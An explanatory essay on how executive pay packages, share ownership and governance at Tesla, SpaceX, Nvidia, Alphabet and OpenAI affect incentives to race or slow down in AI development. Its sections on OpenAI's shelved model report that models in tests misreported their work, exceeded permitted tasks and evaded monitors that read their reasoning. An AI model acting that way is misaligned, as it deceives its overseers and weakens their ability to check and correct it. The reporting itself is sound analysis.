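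Market prices should reflect the risk of a disaster much better if markets would stay open afterwards. A swarm of AI agents that disabled banks and payment systems for a month would cost nearly every company money, and investors would survive to bear the losses. Under Gordon's theory, a diversified shareholder has a good financial reason to pay for protection against such a disaster. If the same precautions also reduced the risk of extinction, savers would get that benefit without any fund manager having to price it.

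## Pay packages tied to company value at Tesla, SpaceX, Nvidia and Alphabet

Executives of AI firms are usually far less diversified than the savers and funds that own most of the shares. If Tesla's share price rose 10% from its close on 4 December 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, would gain $28.7 billion. Sundar Pichai, who runs the much larger Alphabet, would gain roughly $65 million from a 10% rise in Alphabet's shares. Neither man's published pay terms include a target for AI safety.

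### What Tesla's award requires

Investors value Tesla above about a dozen other carmakers combined because they hope for driverless taxis, robots and advances in AI, according to Peterson, in *Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Last Year Surpassed $158 Billion*. In September 2025, Tesla's board granted Musk 423.7 million restricted shares, about 12% of the company, in twelve equal instalments. For each instalment, the contract in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) requires the company to reach a set market capitalisation and to have met a set number of twelve operating goals.

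| Instalment | Market capitalisation | Operating goals met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0tn | 1 |
| 2 to 10 | $2.5tn to $6.5tn, in steps of $0.5tn | 2 to 10 |
| 11 | $7.5tn | 11 |
| 12 | $8.5tn | 12 |

Four of the goals concern products: 20 million cars delivered since Tesla began, 10 million active subscriptions to its driving software, one million robots delivered and one million robotaxis in service. The other eight are levels of annual profit before interest, tax and some other costs. They start at $50 billion and rise to $400 billion, which Tesla must reach in three separate years. Musk can meet the goals in any order, so if profits and the share price rose enough, he could earn eight instalments without Tesla delivering any robots.

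Tesla's market capitalisation must meet the target on average over both six months and 30 days, so a brief jump in the share price isn't enough. Musk has until September 2035 to meet the targets. Shares he earns in the first five years vest in March 2033 and later ones in September 2035, provided he still runs Tesla or leads its product development or operations. He must keep all the shares for at least five years after earning them.

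The contract deals with safety only indirectly. From September 2028, Musk can earn instalments based on market capitalisation alone if a law, a war or another outside event seriously hinders Tesla's robots, robotaxis or driving software, provided the one-year average also meets the target. He could therefore still receive the award if a government banned robotaxis. But if Tesla held back its robotaxis for safety reasons, that would be unlikely to count as an outside event, and Musk would still have to meet the other goals.

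Tesla can take back vested shares if it has to restate its accounts. It can also dismiss Musk for wilful gross misconduct that harms the company, and he would then lose his unvested shares. An accident caused by a rushed product would probably not count as such misconduct, because the contract excuses acts he reasonably believed to be in Tesla's interest.

### Restricted shares that pay like options

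The award consists of restricted shares, but it pays like stock options. When the shares vest, Tesla keeps back $334.09 for each, which was the share price on the day of the grant, unless Musk pays that amount in cash:

gain = vested shares × (share price − $334.09)

The shares were worth about $141.5 billion on that day, according to the pay consultants Meridian Compensation Partners (2025). The deduction equals that amount, so Musk would receive nothing if the price never rose. Tesla's first estimate of the award's value, $87.75 billion, therefore reflected only the chance that the price would rise.

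If Tesla's value reached $8.5 trillion, the award would be worth about $878 billion, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk's $1 Trillion Pay Package Requires Tesla Stock to Grow Roughly Sixfold*. The article attributes the difference from the widely reported $1 trillion to tax, but it is explained by the deduction of $334.09 a share.

Musk reported owning 699.6 million Tesla shares in June 2026, not counting the award (Musk, 2026, *Schedule 13G*). Tesla closed at $410.65 on 4 December, according to *Tesla und SpaceX* (2026). At that price the company was worth about $1.6 trillion, and a 10% rise would add $28.7 billion to the value of Musk's shares. The rise would not earn him any of the award, because the first instalment requires a share price of about $507, 23% above the December close. Once the price had held at that level and Tesla had met one goal, he would earn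 shares worth $6.1 billion after the deduction. If he had already earned all twelve instalments, a 10% rise from the December price would bring him $17.4 billion on top of the $28.7 billion.

### The vote and later changes

Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025, with 77% of the votes cast for or against. If Musk voted his own shares in favour, about 72% of the other votes supported it. Norway's state fund voted against because of the award's size, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on one person. SHARE (2025), a Canadian investor group, also urged a vote against, and pointed out that Tesla's share price had moved by at least 5% on 33 days that year. Such swings make an option more valuable, although they worry most shareholders.

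The board defended the award, writing to shareholders that other companies were racing to be first to market with new AI and that Tesla could not risk losing Musk.

Tesla's board also gave Musk a smaller award of 96 million shares in August 2025, because a Delaware court had cancelled the options he received in 2018. The state's supreme court restored those options in December, and Musk forfeited the 96 million shares in April 2026, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*. He has exercised the restored options, but must stay at Tesla until January 2028 to keep the 286 million shares he received from them. Tesla reported his 2025 pay as $158.4 billion, including $26 billion for the forfeited award, but his realised pay that year was zero.

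A merger with SpaceX could change the 2025 award much more. Committees of independent directors from both companies are negotiating, but on 3 December, Tesla's chair said they had not reached an agreement. If the deal counted as a change of control, the operating goals would no longer apply. The number of shares Musk earned would depend on Tesla's value, calculated at the higher of its last closing price and the deal price, and he would lose the rest.

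At SpaceX's closing price of $132.01 on 4 December, an offer of 3.5 SpaceX shares for each Tesla share would value Tesla at about $1.8 trillion, and Musk would earn nothing from the award. An offer of four shares would value it at nearly $2.1 trillion, and he would earn one instalment, worth about $6.8 billion after the deduction. Musk said in December that he "should not receive those stock option awards simply for merging", according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla And SpaceX ‘Better Together’?*. At either price, a merger would cancel most of the award, so he might well ask for a new one.

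### SpaceX, Nvidia and Alphabet

SpaceX has promised Musk one billion shares, each with ten votes, in 15 instalments tied to market capitalisation. Fortune (2026) reports that the last instalment requires a valuation of $7.5 trillion. But he receives no shares until at least a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars, and the award has no deadline. The Mars condition is so remote that the award probably has little influence on how fast SpaceX develops AI. SpaceX's prospectus also describes another award for building data centres in space, which rewards computing power more directly.

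The shares Musk already owns matter much more. He held about five billion shares before the IPO, according to Fortune, so a 10% rise from the December price would make them worth $66 billion more. He also controls roughly 80% of SpaceX's votes.

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and owned about 3.5% of it in 2025. In November 2025, when the company was worth $4.3 trillion, his stake was worth around $150 billion. A 10% rise in Nvidia's value would have added $15 billion to it, about 300 times the $49.9 million Nvidia reported as his pay for the year to January 2025. According to its 2025 proxy statement, Nvidia ties his cash bonus to revenue, and his stock awards to operating profit and to its three-year shareholder return compared with the S&P 500. These measures reward growth, but changing them would hardly affect his incentives because his pay is so small compared with his stake.

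Pichai is a hired manager with a much smaller stake. The three-year package that Alphabet announced in March 2026 could pay him up to $692 million:

| Part of the package | Value at target | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Salary over three years | $6m | $6m |
| Restricted shares | $84m | $84m |
| Performance shares | $126m | $252m |
| Units in Waymo (driverless cars) | $130m | $260m |
| Units in Wing (delivery drones) | $45m | $90m |

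The number of performance shares Pichai receives depends on how Alphabet's shareholder return compares with that of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies. Bloomberg put Pichai's own holding at about $440 million in July 2025. A 10% rise in Alphabet's share price would add about $65 million in all, made up of $44 million on that holding, $8 million on the restricted shares and $13 million on the performance shares if he receives the target number. The real figure will differ because Alphabet's share price has changed and Pichai regularly sells shares.

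The next table compares the four companies' pay packages. The prices date from December 2026 for Tesla and SpaceX, November 2025 for Nvidia, and both July 2025 and the March 2026 grant for Alphabet.

| Executive | Gain from a 10% rise | Weight of AI safety in pay targets |
|---|---|---|
| Musk at SpaceX | about $66bn | None |
| Musk at Tesla | $28.7bn | None |
| Huang at Nvidia | about $15bn | None |
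| Pichai at Alphabet | about $65m | None |

### Why options reward risk

Suppose an executive has an option to buy a share at 100 and must choose between two plans. The safe plan leaves the share price at 110. The risky plan has an even chance of taking it to 160 or 40.

| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a share | 110 | 160 | 40 | 100 |
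| Value of the option | 10 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

Shareholders do better with the safe plan, which gives them 110 instead of an average of 100. But the executive does three times as well with the gamble, because shareholders bear the whole loss if the company's value falls from 100 to 40.

Targets based on market capitalisation can strengthen this effect, because an executive who just misses one gets nothing for it. Suppose Tesla has met one operating goal, and Musk can choose between a certain 10% rise in the share price and an even chance of a 30% rise or a 30% fall. The certain rise leaves Tesla short of the $2 trillion target, so he earns no shares. The gamble gives him a 50% chance of an instalment worth about $7 billion, or $3.5 billion on average.

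Musk would still be better off with the certain rise, because it adds $28.7 billion to the value of his other shares, while the gamble adds nothing to them on average. An executive who had the award but owned no other shares would prefer the gamble. The award would influence Musk more if he were considering a very ambitious plan. If Tesla reached a value of $8.5 trillion, the award would be worth about half as much as all his other Tesla shares.

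### Why a founder may prefer safety

A founder who has most of their wealth in one company may turn down a risk that other shareholders would take. Suppose the safe plan again leads to a share price of 110, but the gamble now leads to either 170 or 60, averaging 115. An investor with 1% of their savings in the company would choose the gamble, because even the bad outcome would hardly affect them.

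For the founder, the same outcome could mean losing nearly half of everything they own. Economists often assume that people value a given percentage change in wealth equally, however rich they are. On that assumption, the founder would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed √(170 × 60), or about 101, and so would choose the safe plan.

Borrowing against their shares gives founders another reason to fear a large fall in the share price. Peterson reports that Musk had 207.5 million Tesla shares he could use as collateral for loans, about 30% of the shares he owned in June. If the price fell far enough, lenders could demand more collateral or repayment.

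But this caution is about the company's survival, and a founder may think falling behind in AI is the greatest danger to it. Unlike a diversified owner, such a founder also has no financial reason to avoid harming other companies.

### What studies of equity pay have found

Companies that expect to take risks may choose managers and pay that suit those risks, so simply comparing companies can't show what effect pay has. Researchers have therefore looked for changes in pay or risk that the companies did not plan.

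*How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend, 2017) uses the timing of option grants to measure their effect on risk. Many companies fix grants several years ahead, so the number of options can jump in a year when nothing else about the business has changed. A 10% increase in new options raised share price volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%. At a company with annual volatility of 40%, that would mean a rise to between 41.1% and 41.7%. The companies became riskier mostly by borrowing more. If the result carries over to AI firms, options may encourage debt-financed data centres more than bolder research.

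In *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (2013), Todd Gormley, David Matsa and Todd Milbourn studied companies whose workers had handled chemicals that were newly found to cause cancer. The discovery put these companies at risk of expensive lawsuits, and their boards then reduced managers' exposure to the share price. Managers whose options gave them less reward for risk cut borrowing and research spending and built up cash. They also bought companies in unrelated industries, which tended to destroy value for shareholders. The discovery is the closest parallel to an AI accident that reveals a new danger, and the study suggests that weaker rewards for risk would make managers somewhat more careful.

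From about 2005, new accounting rules required American companies to count stock options as an expense, and many sharply reduced them. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (2012), by Rachel Hayes, Michael Lemmon and Mingming Qiu, however, found little evidence that these companies then took less risk.

The date when executives can sell their shares also matters. *Equity Vesting and Investment*, by Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, measures how much of each chief executive's equity was due to vest in the coming year. Boards had set those dates years earlier, so the dates were unlikely to reflect the company's current opportunities. In a 2013 version, research growth was lower at companies in the top quarter for vesting equity than at those in the bottom quarter. The difference equaled 0.11% of the company's assets, or 37% of average research growth. Executives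 about to sell shares seem to cut spending that lowers this year's profit.

These studies are fairly good evidence that pay has a modest effect on risk. They mostly cover ordinary companies and professional managers, so they apply better to Pichai than to Musk or Huang, whose wealth depends mainly on shares they already own.

### Whether pay drives these executives

Competition explains the pace of AI development at Alphabet better than Pichai's pay does. Musk stands to gain about a thousand times as much as Pichai from the same percentage rise in company value, so if pay determined the pace, Alphabet should be much more relaxed about it than SpaceX. But Google was releasing new models every few weeks in the autumn of 2026. The comparison isn't perfect, because Alphabet's founders have large holdings and most of the votes, and Pichai may be following their wishes.

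Musk has said that control mattered more to him than money in the Tesla vote. He wanted enough votes to stop anyone else from controlling the company's future "robot army", which he thought might endanger humanity in the wrong hands. The award fits that account, because he can vote the shares as soon as he earns them, years before they vest. But he also had a reason to play down the money while shareholders were deciding whether to approve the award.

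Executives sometimes publicly express beliefs that go against their financial interests. SpaceX's shares fell 2% after Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, a drop that would cost him about $13 billion at the December price. But his brief message of support did not commit SpaceX to slowing down.

Pay and competition are hard to separate because each reinforces the other. Tesla's board used the AI race to justify Musk's award, and the award gives him another reason to win that race. Founders who are already immensely rich are probably motivated more by status, control and belief in the technology than by another grant of shares. But the managers below them may still be making their fortunes, so the terms of their contracts could matter a good deal to them.

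### Longer holding periods, company debt and recovery of pay

A longer holding period makes it harder for executives to profit from decisions whose damage appears late. Suppose a rushed product raises the share price from 100 to 160 this year, but its faults bring the price down to 80 in the third year, where it stays. With an option to buy shares at 100, an executive who can sell after a year makes 60 per share, while one who must wait five years makes nothing. Musk's Tesla award already has this protection. However, the Edmans study suggests that executives who can't sell soon spend more on research, so longer holding periods might speed up AI development.

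Paying executives partly in company debt would make them share lenders' fear of default. In the earlier example of a company that owed 100, the bold plan gave shareholders 50 more than the cautious one and lenders 30 less. An executive with 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt would gain 0.5 and lose 0.3, so would still choose the bold plan. With 3% of the debt, the executive would lose 0.9 and would prefer the cautious plan.

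Investors seem to believe that executives take less risk when their company owes them money. In *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (2011), Chenyang Wei and David Yermack looked at companies that had to disclose how much they owed their chief executives in pensions and deferred pay. Where the amounts were large, bond prices rose, share prices fell and both became less volatile. But Nvidia and Alphabet are so unlikely to default that their debt would barely lose value if they took more risk with AI. At a heavily indebted developer, an executive paid in debt might also share lenders' dislike of a safety pause.

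Taking back pay after harm, often called clawback, is the most direct remedy. US stock exchanges require it only when a company restates its accounts. Since 2015, British banks have had to be able to take back senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years in cases of serious misconduct or failures of risk management.

Even a strict rule like this may not deter an executive if accidents are unlikely. In the first option example, the gamble was worth 30 to the executive and the safe plan 10. If the gamble also had a one in ten chance of an accident, and the company took back all the pay after one, the gamble would still be worth 27. The safe plan would pay better only if the chance of an accident exceeded two in three. The rule would also be useless after a disaster that left no company or court to enforce it.

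A safety target could reward executives for caution before anything goes wrong. Microsoft does something similar with cybersecurity, which has determined a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses since July 2024. After serious security failures, chief executive Satya Nadella asked for a smaller bonus for that year and received $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. The cut was only about 7% of his total pay of $79.1 million.

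To balance the gain from a 10% rise in Alphabet's shares, about $65 million of Pichai's pay would need to depend on safety. That is roughly half the target value of his performance shares, and Alphabet's board could easily afford it. Tesla would need to tie $28.7 billion of Musk's pay to safety, nearly five times what he would earn on reaching the first step. Safety targets can also fail if executives choose tests they know they will pass, so outside evaluators would have to set and check the tests.

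Boards could also stop penalising executives for caution. Tesla already excuses Musk from some product goals if a government restricts its robots. It could do the same if outside evaluators advised the company to delay the robots, so that he would not have to choose between following their advice and meeting the goals. He would still lose money if the delay lowered the share price.

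## OpenAI: employee shares, the 2023 board dispute and the postponed listing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds no shares of his own in the company, so he would gain almost nothing directly from a 10% rise in its value. Many of his employees hold a lot of shares, and they helped bring him back after the board dismissed him in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI postponed its IPO and held back a new model, citing safety for both decisions.

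### The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI intended the cap to attract capital and staff while leaving most of the value to the public if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks.

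Only a minority of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could have a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and staff also signed a statement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

A cap of 100 sounds too high to matter, but OpenAI grew so fast that some investors came close to it. Khosla Ventures put in $50 million when the company was worth $1 billion. By late 2023 that stake was worth $4.3 billion on paper, or 86 times the original sum, according to Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force*. With a cap of 100, Khosla could have gained only another 16%, however large OpenAI became. (Sacra's figure seems to ignore the shares OpenAI issued in between, so the true multiple was probably lower.)

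OpenAI may already have planned to loosen its caps on investors' profits. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* cites 2023 reports, which OpenAI had not acknowledged, that the caps would rise 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the caps. It argued that they had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (quoted in Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Competition makes it less likely that one group of investors will end up with a huge part of the world's wealth, but it also makes a race more likely, and investors without a cap have more to gain from winning one.

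### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications", Fortune (2023) reports. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Helen Toner, another director, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that one starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide in others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

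The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor could overrule it, not even Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion and owned 49% of the company beneath the nonprofit. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The signers included Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed him. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

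The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In a tender offer, investors buy shares from existing holders, and the company receives nothing. A day after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. When Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale, which could reach $1 billion or more, was back on track. It closed in February 2024 at a valuation of about $80 billion, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI seals tender offer with a valuation of $80 billion* (2024).

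### Whether the share sale brought Altman back

The sums were life-changing for many employees. A similar sale in early 2023 had valued OpenAI at about $29 billion. Shares worth $1 million at that valuation were worth about $3 million at the new one, and would have lost two-thirds of their value if the valuation had fallen back to $29 billion. If 700 employees had shared the $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.4 million, though former staff and investors could also sell.

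Some employees later admitted that the letter was a bargaining chip. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), summarising Business Insider's reporting, says staff had little desire to work at Microsoft. They considered it slow and bureaucratic, and they feared losing the money from their shares.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Microsoft's technology chief had publicly promised to match OpenAI employees' pay, although that didn't guarantee the value of their OpenAI shares. OpenAI had also hired quickly in 2023, which means many of the employees who signed the letter can't have had much stock to sell. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that she signed only because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The board's silence about its reasons can't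 have helped its case either, since employees who might have agreed with the directors had very little basis for doing so.

The outcome would probably have been the same without the tender offer. With the sale only weeks away, employees had more to lose by siding with the board, but even without it they would have owned shares that depended on OpenAI's survival, and Microsoft would still have made it easy to leave. Most of the company's value lay in people who could quit within days, whatever the voting rules were.

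The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of moving too fast, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a board ordered a pause. But such a board would need the support of many employees, and equity pay gives them a reason to object.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He told the New York Times that this put about $1.7 million at risk, the vast majority of his net worth.

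Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their equity.

The public learns about safety problems at AI firms partly from former employees, and this clause gave them a financial reason to keep quiet. Kokotajlo refused to sign, but outsiders can't tell how many others signed despite having something to say.

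### Who has owned and controlled OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation in which all shareholders hold ordinary shares without a cap. The October figures below come from OpenAI's *Our structure*. The second column gives estimates for after the $122 billion funding round of March 2026, assuming that OpenAI issued new shares for the whole sum and nothing else changed.

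| Owner | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% |
| Microsoft | about 27% | 23% |
| Current and former staff, other investors | 47% | 40% |
| Investors in the March round | – | 14% |

The foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its shares and warrant were worth about $167 billion in total at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year.

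The change gave the nonprofit different financial incentives. Suppose investors were entitled to the first 100 units of OpenAI's value under their caps. The nonprofit would have received nothing if the company were worth 80, and 200 if it were worth 300. With 26% of the shares, it gets 21 in the first case and 78 in the second. The old claim resembled a stock option that paid out only after enormous success, whereas the new one grows with every rise in the share price, as Taylor (2025) notes with approval in *Built to benefit everyone*. The foundation therefore has less reason than before to gamble on dominance, but more to lose from an ordinary slowdown. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 10% fall would cost it about $27 billion.

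Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so Microsoft has no say in who sits on the board even though it holds slightly more shares than the foundation. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the normal rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh the two. The memorandum explicitly mentions halting a release but not stopping a training run, although the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models.

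This structure has a weakness because largely the same people run the foundation and the company. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Delaware required at least one more foundation-only director within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

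The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought the original plan, still considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. But it welcomes the power to halt a release and calls the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. These judgements are compatible because, although the committee now has clear authority to stop a model's release, its members would need to be willing to use it against colleagues who sit on both boards.

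### What the staff and Altman own

Employees' stakes have grown sharply since 2023. In October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, more than six times the planned size of the 2023 sale, at a valuation of $500 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of that year that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who testified for OpenAI in the Musk trial, confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

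According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. A 10% rise in OpenAI's value would therefore add about $3 billion to his stake, more than forty times what Pichai would gain from the same percentage rise at Alphabet.

Altman earns a reported salary of around $76,000 and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI through an old investment in the start-up fund Y Combinator. He now says that taking no shares was a mistake, because people find it hard to trust someone who says he doesn't want them (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that would be "closer to true" and that the job was the most interesting in the world.

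Altman's stakes in nine companies that deal with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to a court document cited in Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*. The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has agreed to supply OpenAI with power. If OpenAI's demand for electricity raised Helion's value by 10%, Altman would gain $170 million. He testified that he had recused himself from the 2024 agreement between the two companies.

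OpenAI has competed as hard as any developer under Sam Altman, a chief executive with almost no direct stake in the company, which makes it harder to blame the AI race on executives' shares. However, others involved in the company's decisions do have large stakes, as do the employees who could leave for a competitor.

### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors at a valuation of $852 billion. SpaceX raised less in its record IPO in June. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. (The headline uses Singapore dollars.) But $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. If OpenAI had to pay 10% a year to raise that sum elsewhere, each year without a listing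 would cost it $3.5 billion.

OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June and said that a listing might take a while because some things were easier to do as a private company. On 12 September, Fortune published an interview in which Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He said that, given the safety situation, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that he was happy to do the safety work as a private company, which *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) also reports. Amodei published his call for a slower pace the same day.

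Safety can't have been the original reason for the 2027 date. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, notes that OpenAI had been moving towards a 2027 listing for months and had by then offered at least three explanations. In June the reported reason was price, as Altman was said to have rejected an earlier listing at a lower valuation and to be holding out for $1 trillion. SpaceX's shares had also fallen sharply after an initial jump, and the war with Iran had unsettled markets.

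Anthropic listed in November, when AI shares were falling, and still found plenty of buyers, so weak markets alone do not convincingly explain OpenAI's postponement. OpenAI's finances were much harder to present to the public. In the second quarter of 2026, its operating loss rose to $12.3 billion from $9.3 billion the quarter before, on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to Financial Express (2026). The second-quarter loss was more than twenty times Anthropic's loss in the third quarter.

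OpenAI was not short of cash either. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told staff in August that the March round gave the company flexibility. Even without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the round's remaining $87 billion would cover seven quarters of losses at the second-quarter rate. Actual cash use differs somewhat from the reported loss, which includes stock pay that uses no cash and excludes spending on equipment.

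Friar also told staff in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or possibly earlier if business kept improving. Altman's statement ruled out the earlier date. Safety concerns may therefore have prevented OpenAI from listing in the last months of 2026, but they probably didn't cause most of the delay. Within four days of the interview, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a new private funding round, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026). A private round would let OpenAI raise money without yet facing the scrutiny that comes with selling shares to the public.

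### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly gave the reasons, so it isn't clear whether the foundation's committee had to use its power.

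OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, while it was raising money and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

A rough estimate puts the cost of the wait at about $1 billion, or less than 0.1% of OpenAI's value. Gulf News reports that revenue rose 20% after the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. A similar rise from GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-October, when OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, would have added $10 billion a year, or about $1 billion over the five weeks. The cost would have been far higher if large customers had moved to Anthropic for good.

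The delay may have done little for safety. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most measures. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is close to one of Jain's reasons for shelving its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may still be a large improvement on the one OpenAI shelved.

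GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model meeting OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement that the company released to customers. OpenAI had skipped one release but was still competing with other developers. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra and higher scores than Anthropic's best public model on a test of professional work.

OpenAI stopped some model development for two weeks in the summer, after two of its models were involved in the Hugging Face breach, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. In November, Bloomberg reported that the company had briefly stopped training its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off their internet access. Neither pause lasted long enough to cost much revenue.

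### Effects on partners' shares

Investors in OpenAI's partners have reacted strongly to news about OpenAI's sales. The April figures in the table come from Hindustan Times' *AI Worries Have Returned to Wall Street. Now Come Earnings*, and the October figures from Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Lower As Report Of Weaker-Than-Expected OpenAI Revenue Drags Chipmakers*.

| Partner | April 2026: OpenAI misses its targets for revenue and users | October 2026: OpenAI's revenue is lower than reported |
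|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −4% | more than −5% |
| AMD | more than −3% | about −4% |
| Nvidia | −1.6% | nearly −3% |

SoftBank's shares fell more than 9% in April and CoreWeave's fell 5.8%, while Microsoft's rose 1%. Oil prices and bond yields had also jumped in October, so OpenAI's revenue wasn't the only cause.

According to NDTV Profit's *Wall Street Highlights*, the October news was that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, when some reports had said nearly $70 billion. Revenue was still almost twice the second-quarter rate, but partners' share prices had come to depend on even faster growth.

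Rai's account of the shelved model, by contrast, doesn't mention share prices. This is thin evidence that they didn't react, but holding back one model has little effect on Oracle or Nvidia as long as OpenAI keeps using and ordering computing power. A revenue shortfall, however, raises doubts about whether OpenAI can pay for what it has ordered.

### Whether private money made delay easier

Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make decisions that weren't obviously good for its business or shareholders. A private company has no daily share price and doesn't have to publish quarterly results. If OpenAI had been selling shares to the public in September, it would also have had to consider warning buyers that its next flagship model had failed internal safety tests, which could have hurt the sale.

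But private investors react to the market too. OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. As AI shares fell, it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*. By November it had received about $11 billion and expected no more than $20 billion in all, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. OpenAI loses $12 billion a quarter, so it can't ignore investors for long, whether or not its shares are listed.

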